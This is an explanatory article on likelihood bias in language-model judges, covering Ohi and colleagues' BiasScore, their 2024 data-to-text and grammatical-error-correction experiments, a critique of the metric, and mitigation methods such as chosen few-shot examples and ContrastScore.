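# Likelihood bias: why language-model judges overrate text they find probable

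## What likelihood is, and when favouring it is a bias

Likelihood bias is a systematic error in how language models grade text. A large language model (LLM) is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Researchers and companies now routinely use LLMs to score summaries, translations and chatbot answers, which human raters used to do. A model with likelihood bias scores text higher than human raters do if it assigns the text a high probability, and lower if it assigns the text a low probability.

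Masanari Ohi, Masahiro Kaneko, Ryuto Koike, Mengsay Loem and Naoaki Okazaki, all then at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, named and measured the bias in 2024. They published the work three times under essentially the same title. A Japanese paper, *大規模言語モデルにおける評価バイアスの尤度に基づく緩和* (2024), appeared in March at the meeting of Japan's Association for Natural Language Processing. The English paper, *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), followed in August in Findings of the ACL, a companion volume to the main proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The peer-reviewed journal version appeared in the *Journal of Natural Language Processing* in 2025. Some listings spell Ohi's surname Oi.

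### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score a text or to choose the better of two. The practice is usually called LLM-as-a-judge, a name that comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). A scoring prompt typically contains a task description, a criterion such as "coherence" with a scale from 1 to 5, and the text to be scored. The model then writes a number.

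Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) refined that last step in *G-EVAL*. They noticed that a judge often gives most texts the same digit and rarely uses decimals, which leaves many texts tied. They therefore averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. If a judge puts probability 0.3 on a score of 3, 0.5 on 4 and 0.2 on 5, the text receives 3.9. Ohi and colleagues calculate their judges' scores the same way.

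LLM judges displaced older automatic measures, the best known of which are BLEU and ROUGE. These count the words and short word sequences that a text shares with a reference text, usually written by a person. Producing references for a new task is expensive, and a good paraphrase can score badly because it uses different words. For example, "The cat was asleep on the couch" and "A kitten slept on the sofa" share only the words "on" and "the".

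The scores also match human opinion poorly. Liu and colleagues tested several measures on SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings. They compared each measure with the ratings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the texts in the same order and around 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Averaged over four criteria, the correlation was 0.19 for the simplest form of ROUGE and 0.51 for a judge built on GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model.

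A correlation of 0.51 is far from perfect, and later work gives more reason for caution. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of comparisons without ties, slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another (81%). But two raters will agree fairly often by chance. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including models released in spring 2026, on the same set of questions. They corrected for chance with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement. A judge with about 85% raw agreement had a kappa of only about 0.48. Using language models as judges has spread regardless, and Norman and colleagues describe it as the dominant way to evaluate language models.

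Besides evaluation, judges are used to give feedback or rewards to a model during training and to label or generate data (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*). In either use, a judge's systematic errors can pass into the systems that learn from its scores.

Ohi and colleagues looked for likelihood bias in two tasks:

- Data-to-text is the task of turning structured facts into sentences. From the record (Ada Lovelace, birthplace, London), a system might write "Ada Lovelace was born in London."
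- Grammatical error correction (GEC) is the task of rewriting a sentence so that its grammar is correct. From "She go to school yesterday", a system should produce "She went to school yesterday."

In both data-to-text generation and grammatical error correction (GEC), the judge sees the input and the output, and scores the output on one criterion at a time. The data-to-text criteria include fluency (whether the sentence reads naturally) and data coverage (whether it contains all the facts in the input). The GEC criteria are grammar and fluency.

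### Likelihood, log-likelihood and perplexity

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It gives each token a probability that depends on everything before it. The likelihood of a text is the product of these probabilities:

P(text) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Multiplying many token probabilities soon gives an unmanageably small number, so researchers usually report its natural logarithm, called the log-likelihood, which equals the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. The log-likelihood is almost always negative, and a value closer to zero means the text is more probable.

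Perplexity adjusts for length. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the standard definition, which is *e* raised to the negative of the average log-likelihood per token. *Discrete Diffusion Models for Language Generation* (2025) gives an equivalent formula, P(text) to the power −1/n, where n is the number of tokens. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were picking each token from four equally probable candidates.

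The two measures can rank texts differently, as a small example shows.

| Token probabilities | Likelihood | Log-likelihood | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.01 | −4.6 | 4.6 |
| 0.4, six times | 0.004 | −5.5 | 2.5 |

The six-token text is less likely as a whole, because each additional token multiplies the total probability by a number below one, but it is more predictable per token. A judge that favours high likelihood and one that favours low perplexity would therefore disagree about this pair. The difference matters when comparing studies, because Ohi and colleagues use the log-likelihood of the whole output, while work on related biases often uses perplexity.

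Likelihood also depends on what comes before the text. Ohi and colleagues calculate the probability of the output given a short task description and the input. "Ada Lovelace was born in London" is improbable as the opening of an arbitrary document. It is highly probable after an instruction to describe the record (Ada Lovelace, birthplace, London), and the same sentence ending in "Paris" is much less probable. Conditional likelihood therefore partly reflects whether a sentence fits its input, as well as how natural it sounds.

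### Why one might expect a bias

Before researchers prompted models for scores, some used likelihood itself as the score. GPTScore, a method from 2023, rates a text by the probability that a model assigns to it after a suitable instruction, on the assumption that good text is probable text. This assumption has some support. In the SummEval comparison by Liu and colleagues, GPTScore reached an average correlation of 0.42 with human ratings. Prompting the same GPT-3.5 model for a score worked no better at that stage, with an average correlation of 0.40.

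Methods like GPTScore use likelihood to score text, so they favour likely text by design. Ohi and colleagues suspected that a model prompted to write a score might favour it too. Developers train a language model to raise the likelihood of its training text, first on a huge general collection and then on examples of instructions and good responses. The model uses the resulting probabilities to generate everything it writes, including scores, so a sentence's likelihood might affect the score it receives.

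This is only a reason to look for a bias. The score depends on the probabilities of the digits that could follow the prompt, and it doesn't have to rise with the probability of the sentence under review. A model could assign a sentence a tiny probability and still give "5" nearly all the probability when it picks a score. Experiments are needed to show whether the sentence's probability affects its score in practice.

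If the bias does exist, it can do harm because likelihood changes with features that don't affect meaning. Ohi and colleagues give the example of word order, citing *Language Models as an Alternative Evaluator of Word Order Hypotheses* (Kuribayashi, Ito and colleagues, 2020). Japanese allows several orders for a sentence such as "A teacher gave a student a book", since small particles mark who gave what to whom. A model assigns these orders different probabilities even though they mean the same thing.

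Yet the same study shows that these shifts are far from random. Kuribayashi and colleagues took sentences from the web, shuffled parts of them, and asked ten crowdworkers which version of each was better. They kept about 2,600 pairs on which at least nine workers agreed. The models' preferences correlated with the workers' at about 0.9. That figure covers only clear cases, but in those the more probable order was generally the one that Japanese speakers found more natural. The probability of a word order is useful evidence when judging fluency but a distraction when judging meaning.

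Grammar is a similar case, but more complicated. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, treat the probability of a sentence as the result of how probable its message is and whether the writer expressed that message grammatically. A grammatical sentence should therefore be more probable than an ungrammatical one with the same message, but a difference in message can outweigh the difference in grammar. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gave the correct "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the incorrect "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. Hu and colleagues tested the account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As it predicts, differences in probability within closely matched pairs tracked differences in human acceptability judgements, while no single cut-off in probability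 separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in general.

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers reading a model's internal representations separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than log-likelihood did. The classifiers' scores correlated only moderately with log-likelihood. A judge that relied on likelihood to assess grammar would therefore not be using the better information in its internal representations.

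In data-to-text generation and grammatical error correction (GEC), the input fixes most of the message. If a word like "moons" appears in the input, it is less surprising in the output than it would be in an isolated sentence. Outputs still vary in phrasing, order and length, which a judge of content should ignore.

Ohi and colleagues open their paper by illustrating the error they have in mind with two data-to-text outputs, one probable and one improbable. They write that human graders should give the two the same score, but the judge rates the improbable one lower. The example illustrates their hypothesis but is not evidence for it.

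### When following likelihood is an error

Ohi and colleagues define likelihood bias as a departure from human scores. A judge has the bias if its score minus the human score, with both on the same scale, tends to rise with the text's likelihood, so that it scores probable texts too high and improbable ones too low. Their BiasScore measures how strong this tendency is. Giving probable text high marks is not in itself a bias, because human raters also tend to prefer natural, well-formed sentences, and such sentences are often probable.

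Suppose that human raters give a probable sentence 4 for fluency and an improbable one 3. If a judge also gives them 4 and 3, its scores rise with likelihood, but it has no likelihood bias. A judge that gives them 5 and 2 is biased, because it exaggerates the small difference the humans saw. A judge that ignores likelihood and gives both 3.5 makes the opposite mistake, underrating the probable sentence and overrating the improbable one.

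If the criterion is instead data coverage, and both sentences contain every fact, the human raters give each of them 5. The judge that ignores likelihood is then accurate, and any tendency to favour the more likely sentence is a bias. Favouring likely text can therefore be harmless on one criterion and damaging on another.

Ohi and colleagues treat favouring likelihood differently depending on whether the criterion is intrinsic or extrinsic. An intrinsic criterion, such as fluency, concerns the sentence alone. They expect likelihood and quality to go together there, so a judge influenced by likelihood will not necessarily overrate or underrate anything. An extrinsic criterion, such as data coverage or relevance, requires comparing the sentence with the input, and a judge applying it should not reward most of the properties that make a sentence probable.

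The distinction is less sharp than the two labels suggest. Likelihood here is conditional on the input, so a sentence that names the wrong city is less probable because it contradicts the input, and a judge of correctness would sometimes be right to follow likelihood. But a sentence that leaves out one of four facts is usually shorter than a complete one, so fewer token probabilities multiply together to lower its likelihood. It may also be fluent and accurate in everything it contains. A judge that followed likelihood when scoring data coverage could therefore reward the omissions that the criterion is meant to detect.

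The definition also makes human scores the standard, but these have faults. Chehbouni and colleagues review evidence that evaluation studies often define their criteria vaguely or not at all, and that raters interpret them differently from what the researchers intended. Judges also tend to mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance. Random errors in the human ratings would make a relation between likelihood and the judge's errors harder to see, but wouldn't create one. A systematic difference between how humans and the judge apply a criterion could. If human raters took "fluency" to mean "easy to understand" while the judge scored how idiomatic the text was, the judge would mark down clear but unusual sentences more than the humans did. This would look like likelihood bias, even though it came from different definitions of fluency.

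## How the bias is measured, and what the 2024 experiments found

For each output in a dataset, Ohi and colleagues calculate how probable the output is and how far the judge's score lies above or below the human score. BiasScore is the correlation between the two.

### Calculating BiasScore

The first step is to obtain the judge's score, which is the probability-weighted average that Liu and colleagues introduced. A judge may give some probability to words that are not scores, so Ohi and colleagues divide by the total probability of the valid ones. If Q(i) is the probability of score i, then:

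judge's score = Σ i·Q(i) / Σ Q(i)

If a judge gives probability 0.54 to a score of 4, 0.36 to a score of 5 and the remaining 0.10 to other words, the output receives a score of (0.54 × 4 + 0.36 × 5) / 0.90 = 4.4. Researchers still average scores this way, as in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge.

Next comes the Likelihood Score (LS), which is the conditional log-likelihood of the output:

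LS = log P(output | input, task description)

The task description is an instruction to write the text, not to rate it. For data-to-text, it is "Please generate a description of the following xml data". LS therefore measures how likely the model would be to produce this exact output if given the task.

The Unfairness Score (US) is the judge's score minus the human score. The two are often on different scales (in data-to-text, the judge scores from 1 to 5 and the human raters from 0 to 100), so Ohi and colleagues first rescale them to have the same mean and range. A positive US means the judge overrated the output.

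BiasScore is Spearman's rank correlation between LS and US over the whole dataset. It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value indicates likelihood bias. Here is a calculation with four outputs and invented numbers, already rescaled:

| Output | LS | Judge's score | Human score | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12 | 5.0 | 3.6 | +1.4 |
| B | −18 | 4.2 | 5.0 | −0.8 |
| C | −25 | 2.8 | 2.0 | +0.8 |
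| D | −40 | 2.0 | 3.4 | −1.4 |

Output A is the most probable and the most overrated, and D is the least probable and the most underrated. Only B and C swap places between the probability and overrating rankings, so BiasScore is 0.8.

BiasScore uses ranks, so it measures how consistently overrating rises with likelihood, but not how many points a probable text gains. If a judge's errors rose steadily with likelihood but never exceeded a hundredth of a point, BiasScore would be 1. Ohi and colleagues describe it as the slope on a plot of US against LS, but a correlation measures how closely the points follow a trend, not how steep the trend is.

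### The 2024 experiments

For data-to-text, Ohi and colleagues used 2,846 English outputs from WebNLG+, a dataset from a 2020 competition between text-generation systems. Human raters had scored each output on fluency, data coverage, text structure (whether the output is grammatical and well structured), relevance (whether it is based on the input) and correctness (whether it describes the input data correctly).

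For grammatical error correction (GEC), the 2024 study used the 4,221 items of the TMU-GFM-Dataset, which human raters had scored from 0 to 4 for grammar and fluency. The dataset comes from *SOME* (Yoshimura, Kaneko and colleagues, 2020), which trained an automatic measure on human ratings of GEC systems' outputs. Kaneko is also an author of the 2024 study.

The researchers split each dataset 4:1 into training and test data, which left 568 data-to-text outputs and about 840 grammatical error correction (GEC) outputs for testing. The judges were GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct) and Llama2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model Meta released in 2023. Each prompt included eight few-shot examples, which are solved cases for the model to imitate. When measuring the bias, the researchers picked these examples at random from the training data.

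The table gives the results, along with each judge's evaluation performance, meaning the rank correlation between its scores and the human scores.

| Task and criterion | BiasScore, GPT-3.5 | BiasScore, Llama2-13B | Performance, GPT-3.5 | Performance, Llama2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text: relevance | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Data-to-text: data coverage | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
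| Data-to-text: correctness | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Data-to-text: text structure | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Data-to-text: fluency | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| **Data-to-text: total** | **0.38** | **0.17** | **0.48** | **0.40** |
| GEC: grammar | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| GEC: fluency | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| **GEC: total** | **0.43** | **0.21** | **0.45** | **0.48** |

For the totals, Ohi and colleagues averaged each output's scores over the criteria and calculated a new BiasScore from those averages, rather than averaging the rows above.

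All the BiasScores are positive, so both judges tended to overrate probable outputs on every criterion. Chance is an unlikely explanation. In a sample of 568 unrelated outputs, a correlation typically strays from zero by about 0.04, and the smallest BiasScore in data-to-text is 0.17. (The true margin is probably somewhat wider, because several outputs can describe the same record.)

The correlation between likelihood and the judges' errors is moderate for GPT-3.5 and weak for Llama2-13B. Squaring a rank correlation gives the share of variation that two rankings have in common. For the data-to-text totals, that share is about 14% for GPT-3.5 and 3% for Llama2-13B, so most of the variation in the judges' errors was unrelated to likelihood. In their Japanese paper, Ohi and colleagues call a correlation of 0.20 weak and say the results suggest a bias.

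Ohi and colleagues also describe one case from Llama2-13B's fluency scores. The input included the record (MotorSport_Vision, city, Fawkham), and the output was "The Motor sport of Vision is in Fawkham." It ranked 541st of 568 in likelihood. Human raters gave it 85 out of 100, while the judge gave it 2.46 on a scale from 1 to 5, a little over a third of the way up. They attribute the low score to likelihood bias. But the sentence also garbles a name, so a strict judge of fluency might mark it down for that alone.

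These results are for models from 2023. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, Ohi and colleagues name the same two tasks and mention no additional models.

### Why some criteria showed more bias than others

On the data-to-text task, both judges had higher BiasScores for relevance and data coverage, which depend on the input, than for fluency and text structure, which concern only the output. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.42 on the first pair and 0.31 on the second, while Llama2-13B averaged 0.26 and 0.19.

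Ohi and colleagues explain the contrast by their distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic criteria, arguing that following likelihood does less harm where human scores follow it too. They suggest that correctness had an intermediate BiasScore because it depends partly on the input and partly on whether the sentence reads as a reasonable explanation.

The dataset's composition gives this explanation some support. WebNLG+ includes outputs from rule-based systems, which assemble sentences from hand-written grammar and templates. Human raters scored several of these systems among the best for data coverage and relevance but near the bottom for fluency. If Llama2-13B assigns low probability to their stilted sentences, likelihood would follow human ratings of fluency much more closely than ratings of data coverage, as it must for this explanation to hold.

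The numbers for individual criteria support it less firmly. GPT-3.5's BiasScore was 0.40 for data coverage and 0.36 for text structure, and Llama2-13B's was 0.24 for data coverage and 0.20 for fluency. These gaps of 0.04 are about as large as the chance variation in a single BiasScore, and the study has no significance test for differences between criteria. Relevance and fluency differ more clearly, by 0.17 for GPT-3.5 and 0.08 for Llama2-13B.

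The GEC results are harder to reconcile with this explanation. Ohi and colleagues classify both GEC criteria as concerning only the output, which should keep the bias small. Yet GPT-3.5's BiasScore for grammar was 0.46, the highest in the study, and Llama2-13B's was 0.24, the same as its score for data coverage. One possible reason is that LS depends on the input. Language models readily repeat text from their input, so an output that leaves "She go to school yesterday" unchanged could be quite probable. A judge that overlooked the error would then overrate a probable sentence. No one has tested whether this happened in the study.

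GEC could have provided a second test of the contrast, because its dataset also scores meaning, a third criterion that requires comparing the output with the input. Ohi and colleagues left it out because Yoshimura and colleagues had found that it contributed little to the overall evaluation. That may justify excluding it from a combined score, but it doesn't show whether judges are biased when they apply it. The contrast is therefore based on one task and four criteria.

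### What else can raise or lower BiasScore

A simplified formula shows which other factors affect BiasScore. It uses Pearson's correlation, which works with the scores themselves instead of their ranks, and assumes that the judge's scores and the human scores have the same spread, or standard deviation. Let L be the log-likelihood, M the judge's score and H the human score, and let r_LM be the correlation between L and M, and so on. Then:

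BiasScore = (r_LM − r_LH) / √(2 − 2r_MH)

The numerator is the difference between how closely the judge and the humans follow likelihood. The denominator comes from the spread of the judge's errors, M − H. This spread shrinks as the judge and the humans agree more. The study used ranks and matched ranges, so the formula only illustrates how the study's results behave.

Suppose the judge's scores correlate with likelihood at 0.5 and the human scores at 0.3. If the judge's scores and the human scores correlate with each other at 0.48, as GPT-3.5's did overall on data-to-text, BiasScore is 0.2 / 1.02, or about 0.20.

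In a sketch of hypothetical cases, Ohi and colleagues give a judge that assigns scores at random a BiasScore of zero. That is right only if human scores are unrelated to likelihood. If r_LH is 0.3, the random judge's BiasScore is −0.3 / √2, or about −0.21, because a judge that ignores likelihood underrates the probable texts that humans prefer.

The same thing happens, to a lesser degree, to a judge whose scores are the human scores plus random error. If its scores correlate with the human scores at 0.48, they correlate with likelihood at only 0.3 × 0.48 = 0.14, and BiasScore is about −0.15. So random errors push BiasScore below zero when humans favour probable text. GPT-3.5 and Llama2-13B both made many errors and still had positive BiasScores, which strengthens the case that their scores followed likelihood too closely.

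The denominator complicates comparisons because it shrinks as the judge's correlation with humans rises. With a fixed difference of 0.2 between r_LM and r_LH, BiasScore is 0.16 if that correlation is 0.2 and 0.32 if it is 0.8, so the more accurate judge looks twice as biased. GPT-3.5's BiasScore was higher for data coverage (0.40) than for fluency (0.26), even though its lower correlation with humans on data coverage (0.20, against 0.41 on fluency) would tend to reduce the score. Working backwards through the formula gives differences between r_LM and r_LH of about 0.51 for data coverage and 0.28 for fluency, a larger contrast than the BiasScores show.

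Rescaling is a more serious problem. Matching the means has no effect on BiasScore, because it shifts every US by the same amount without changing the ranks. Matching the ranges does affect it, and the range depends only on the highest and lowest scores. If human raters score a few garbled outputs close to 0 and nearly everything else between 80 and 100, those few outputs set the range, and after rescaling most of the human scores could be much closer together than the judge's.

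With unequal spreads, the formula becomes:

BiasScore = (s_M·r_LM − s_H·r_LH) / √(s_M² + s_H² − 2·s_M·s_H·r_MH)

where s_M and s_H are the standard deviations of the judge's and the human scores. Suppose that both sets of scores correlate with likelihood at 0.3 and with each other at 0.48, but the human scores have only 0.7 times the judge's spread. BiasScore is then about 0.10, even though the judge follows likelihood no more closely than the humans do. If the judge's scores have the smaller spread instead, the result is about −0.10. A judge that really exaggerates the differences humans see does have likelihood bias under the definition, but here the extra spread could come from the rescaling alone.

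Random error in the human ratings can have a similar effect when the scores are rescaled. The error widens the spread of the human scores, so matching their spread to the judge's shrinks the differences that reflect real opinions. Random error cannot create a bias if both sets of scores stay on a shared scale. Suppose a perfect judge's scores equal the raters' true opinions, and half the variation in the recorded human scores is random error. If true opinion correlates with likelihood at 0.3, the judge has a BiasScore of about 0.11 after rescaling.

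Effects of this size could account for much of Llama2-13B's total of 0.17 in data-to-text, but are unlikely to account for GPT-3.5's 0.38 and 0.43. Reporting r_LM and r_LH separately for each criterion would be the most direct check, and would also test the explanation for the contrast between criteria. The 2024 papers report neither value.

### Borrowed likelihoods and text length

OpenAI's interface did not provide the likelihoods needed to measure GPT-3.5's bias, so Ohi and colleagues used Llama2-13B's as an approximation. This is reasonable because models trained on large amounts of similar text tend to assign high probability to similar sentences. If the approximation only added random error to LS, it would weaken the correlation, and GPT-3.5's real BiasScores would be higher than the reported ones.

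But the substitution makes the cause of the bias harder to identify. The hypothesis was that a model's own probabilities influence the scores it gives. GPT-3.5 had a higher BiasScore than Llama2-13B on every criterion, even though only Llama2-13B's errors were compared with its own likelihoods. Both models might instead be responding to something correlated with likelihood, such as plain wording or familiar names. The experiments cannot rule this out because they compare outputs that differ in many ways. A stronger test would be to rewrite the same output in more and less probable forms, confirm that human raters score the versions equally, and check whether the judge does too.

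Longer outputs usually have a lower LS because the formula does not divide by the number of tokens.

Output length could affect BiasScore in either direction. In data-to-text, an output that describes more facts is usually longer. If a judge marks long, complicated outputs more harshly than humans do, BiasScore will be positive even if the probability of the wording plays no part. The same will happen if a judge of data coverage fails to notice missing facts, because incomplete outputs tend to be short and overrated. A judge that favours long answers would have the opposite effect, and could hide a real preference for probable wording.

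Repeating the analysis with the average log probability per token, or comparing only outputs of similar length, would help separate the effect of likelihood from that of length. *ContrastScore* (Wang, Larionov and colleagues, 2025) applies BiasScore to newer models and separately reports the correlation between scores and length. The 2024 papers don't report this correlation, so it is unknown how much of their BiasScores comes from length.

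## Ways to reduce the bias

Ohi and colleagues propose reducing the bias by changing only the few-shot examples in the judge's prompt. They measured the bias with eight randomly chosen examples. They then replace these with the eight training outputs on which the judge showed the bias most clearly, each paired with the score human raters gave it.

### Choosing the examples

To find these outputs, the researchers first calculate the Likelihood Score (LS) and Unfairness Score (US) of every output in the training data. They rescale both to have an average of 0 and a range from −1 to 1, and call the results LS* and US*. Each output then receives a value called RS:

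RS = |LS* + US*|

Three invented outputs show what this formula selects.

| LS* | US* | RS | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | Probable and overrated |
| −0.7 | −0.5 | 1.2 | Improbable and underrated |
| 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.1 | Probable and underrated |

The output with an RS of 0.1 has the largest scoring error of the three, but the error is in the opposite direction to the bias. The method does not select this output because showing the judge a probable text with a higher score than the judge gave it could make the judge favour probable text even more.

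Adding the two terms can favor an output that the judge scored almost correctly. An output with LS* = 1.0 and US* = 0.1 has an RS of 1.1, which ranks it above an output with 0.5 on both, whose RS is 1.0. Multiplying the terms would reverse that order (0.1 against 0.25). The formula also doesn't guarantee a mixture. If a few outputs are far less probable than the rest, they could fill most of the eight places, and the examples would mainly lead the judge to score improbable sentences more generously.

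### Results with the chosen examples

Both conditions used eight examples, so only the choice of examples differed. The table gives the values with random examples first, then those with chosen examples. An asterisk marks a change with p < 0.05, and a dagger marks a change that Ohi and colleagues call marginally significant (p < 0.06).

| Task and criterion | BiasScore, GPT-3.5 | BiasScore, Llama2-13B | Performance, GPT-3.5 | Performance, Llama2-13B |
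|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text: relevance | 0.43 → 0.31* | 0.28 → 0.15† | 0.35 → 0.38 | 0.25 → 0.23 |
| Data-to-text: data coverage | 0.40 → 0.32* | 0.24 → 0.16 | 0.20 → 0.30† | 0.24 → 0.25 |
| Data-to-text: correctness | 0.36 → 0.32 | 0.21 → −0.01* | 0.44 → 0.47 | 0.37 → 0.43 |
| Data-to-text: text structure | 0.36 → 0.23* | 0.17 → 0.02* | 0.46 → 0.53* | 0.34 → 0.36 |
| Data-to-text: fluency | 0.26 → 0.29 | 0.20 → 0.00* | 0.41 → 0.55* | 0.33 → 0.52† |
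| **Data-to-text: total** | **0.38 → 0.32†** | **0.17 → 0.02†** | **0.48 → 0.58*** | **0.40 → 0.46** |
| GEC: grammar | 0.46 → 0.37† | 0.24 → 0.24 | 0.48 → 0.54 | 0.45 → 0.46 |
| GEC: fluency | 0.36 → 0.29 | 0.16 → 0.09 | 0.40 → 0.47 | 0.49 → 0.48 |
| **GEC: total** | **0.43 → 0.37** | **0.21 → 0.18** | **0.45 → 0.52** | **0.48 → 0.52** |

In data-to-text, the remedy nearly eliminated Llama2-13B's overall bias but left most of GPT-3.5's in place. GPT-3.5's BiasScore for fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.29, and Llama2-13B's performance on relevance fell from 0.25 to 0.23, so Ohi and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they write that both measures improved "across the board" on this task.

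The increase for fluency may come from the measure itself. BiasScore tends to rise when a judge agrees better with humans, and GPT-3.5's performance on fluency improved a lot. Under the simplified formula given earlier, the difference between how closely the judge and the humans follow likelihood was about 0.28 both before and after. By the same calculation, the difference for GPT-3.5's data-to-text total fell from 0.39 to 0.29, a somewhat larger improvement than the BiasScores indicate.

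In GEC, the changes were smaller, and none was significant at the 0.05 level. Across both tasks, nine of the 36 changes were significant. If the choice of examples made no difference, chance would produce about two, so the effect in data-to-text is probably real. But the reported values don't show how much the results would vary between random sets of eight examples, so part of the improvement could come from comparison with an unlucky random set.

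Ohi and colleagues illustrate the improvement with the "Motor sport of Vision" sentence, which Llama2-13B had underrated. With the chosen examples, its score rose from 2.46 to 4.32, which is 83% of the way up the scale and close to the human score of 85 out of 100. They picked this sentence because its score had improved, so it doesn't show how common the effect is. A judge that had become more generous to every sentence would also have raised this score.

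The remedy needs many more human scores than choosing examples at random does. Eight scored outputs are enough for a prompt with random examples, but Ohi and colleagues chose theirs from roughly 2,300 in data-to-text and 3,400 in GEC. A smaller pool might work, but it would contain fewer clear cases of the bias. Ohi and colleagues also point out that examples make the prompt longer and therefore more expensive, and that eight long documents with their summaries might not fit. Newer models accept much longer prompts, so the limit matters less now, but the added cost remains. As an alternative, Ohi and colleagues suggest fine-tuning (training the judge further on scored cases).

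### Removing the bias or calibrating the judge

The chosen examples might help for reasons unrelated to likelihood. RS favours outputs that the judge scored inaccurately, and the prompt shows their correct scores. The judge could learn from these how human raters use the scale, for example that they forgive small slips in a name, and still rely on likelihood as much as before. This would be calibration, an adjustment of the judge's scores to match human scores.

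Calibration can correct for a judge's leniency without changing the judge itself. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied judges that accepted over 96% of valid outputs but recognised fewer than 25% of invalid ones. On a task involving feedback on 366 high-school Python programs, they used a small set of human labels to fit a regression that models this leniency, and corrected for it.

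Examples could also weaken a judge's tendency to prefer certain scores whatever the text. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) estimates this tendency by asking the model for random numbers, then corrects the scores for it. If the eight selected examples had more varied human scores than the randomly chosen ones, they might improve the judge's performance this way.

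The 2024 results show signs of both effects. GPT-3.5's performance on fluency rose from 0.41 to 0.55, but its bias did not fall, so something other than likelihood must explain most of that gain. Llama2-13B's BiasScore for text structure fell from 0.17 to 0.02 while its performance barely changed, which looks more like a specific change in how its errors relate to likelihood.

Comparing the high-RS examples with other sets would help separate the two explanations. One prompt could contain the outputs with the largest scoring errors, regardless of likelihood. Another could contain outputs with large errors in the opposite direction to the bias, such as probable texts that the judge underrated. The sets should have a similar spread of human scores. If both prompts reduced BiasScore as much as the high-RS examples did, calibration would be the better explanation.

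The difference matters if the judge will score new kinds of text, because what it has learned about how raters treat garbled names might not apply there. It may not matter to a user who only wants scores close to human ones on the same kind of text.

Without human scores, it can be impossible to tell a bias from a real difference in quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a standard statistical model of judges that compare two answers. Its main example is a preference for elaborate answers. Suppose a judge treats the elaborate answers in a set as if they were 3 points better than their plain rivals. They might really be 3 points better, or they might be 1 point better and gain 2 from the bias. Both explanations predict the same verdicts, so collecting more verdicts doesn't help tell them apart.

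Xu and colleagues describe two ways to get the missing information. Researchers can use a few trusted labels to check whether a proposed correction improves the judge's agreement with those labels. They can also give the judge the same content in a plain and an elaborate form. Quality is then equal by design, so any preference must come from the presentation. For likelihood bias, this second method amounts to the rewriting test suggested earlier.

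A correction made without this information relies on the assumption that quality is unrelated to the feature being corrected for. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, corrections based on that assumption began to do harm once the correlation between quality and the feature passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up. Simply subtracting likelihood from a judge's scores is therefore risky, especially for fluency, where probable text is often better.

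Xu and colleagues' results also suggest testing a judge before correcting it. The correction added 0.20 to 0.32 to the share of best answers that five cheaper judges identified, but it did not help the strongest models. The researchers did not test likelihood bias, so it is unclear whether that bias also shrinks in stronger judges.

### Contrasting two models

ContrastScore, the 2025 method by Wang and colleagues, doesn't ask a model to write a score. It belongs with GPTScore and other measures that calculate a score from the probability of the text, and it uses two models of different sizes from the same family. Wang and colleagues call the larger model the expert and the smaller one the amateur. For each token, they calculate

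log |p_expert − 0.1 × p_amateur|

and add the results, giving every token equal weight. When the two models agree, this changes little. If both give a token a probability of 0.9, the value inside the logarithm is 0.81, and a probability of 0.1 becomes 0.09. Both are 10% lower, so the gap between their logarithms stays the same. The method changes the ranking of texts mainly where the models disagree.

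Wang and colleagues give an example from Chinese-to-English translation in which two candidates differ only in the last word. Human raters preferred the one ending in "logo" to the one ending in "product", but the expert alone ranked them the other way, giving "logo" a probability of 0.000457 and "product" 0.002808. The amateur gave "logo" 0.0659. With the formula, the score for "logo" becomes |0.000457 − 0.00659| ≈ 0.0061, more than 13 times the expert's probability, and the better translation ranks first.

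The method is meant to favour text that the expert prefers, but here it worked because the amateur was right. The absolute value lets the amateur raise a token's score when it assigns the token a far higher probability than the expert does. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the amateur can outweigh the expert in this way. The formula's terms can also cancel. If the expert gives a token a probability of 0.05 and the amateur gives it 0.5, the difference is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, even though neither probability is especially low.

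The table compares BiasScores for the larger model alone, for the two models' averaged probabilities, and for ContrastScore. SummEval and QAGS-XSUM contain summaries, while MQM22 and MQM23 contain translations. The two Llama models have 8 billion and 3 billion parameters, and the two Qwen models, from Alibaba, have 7 billion and 3 billion.

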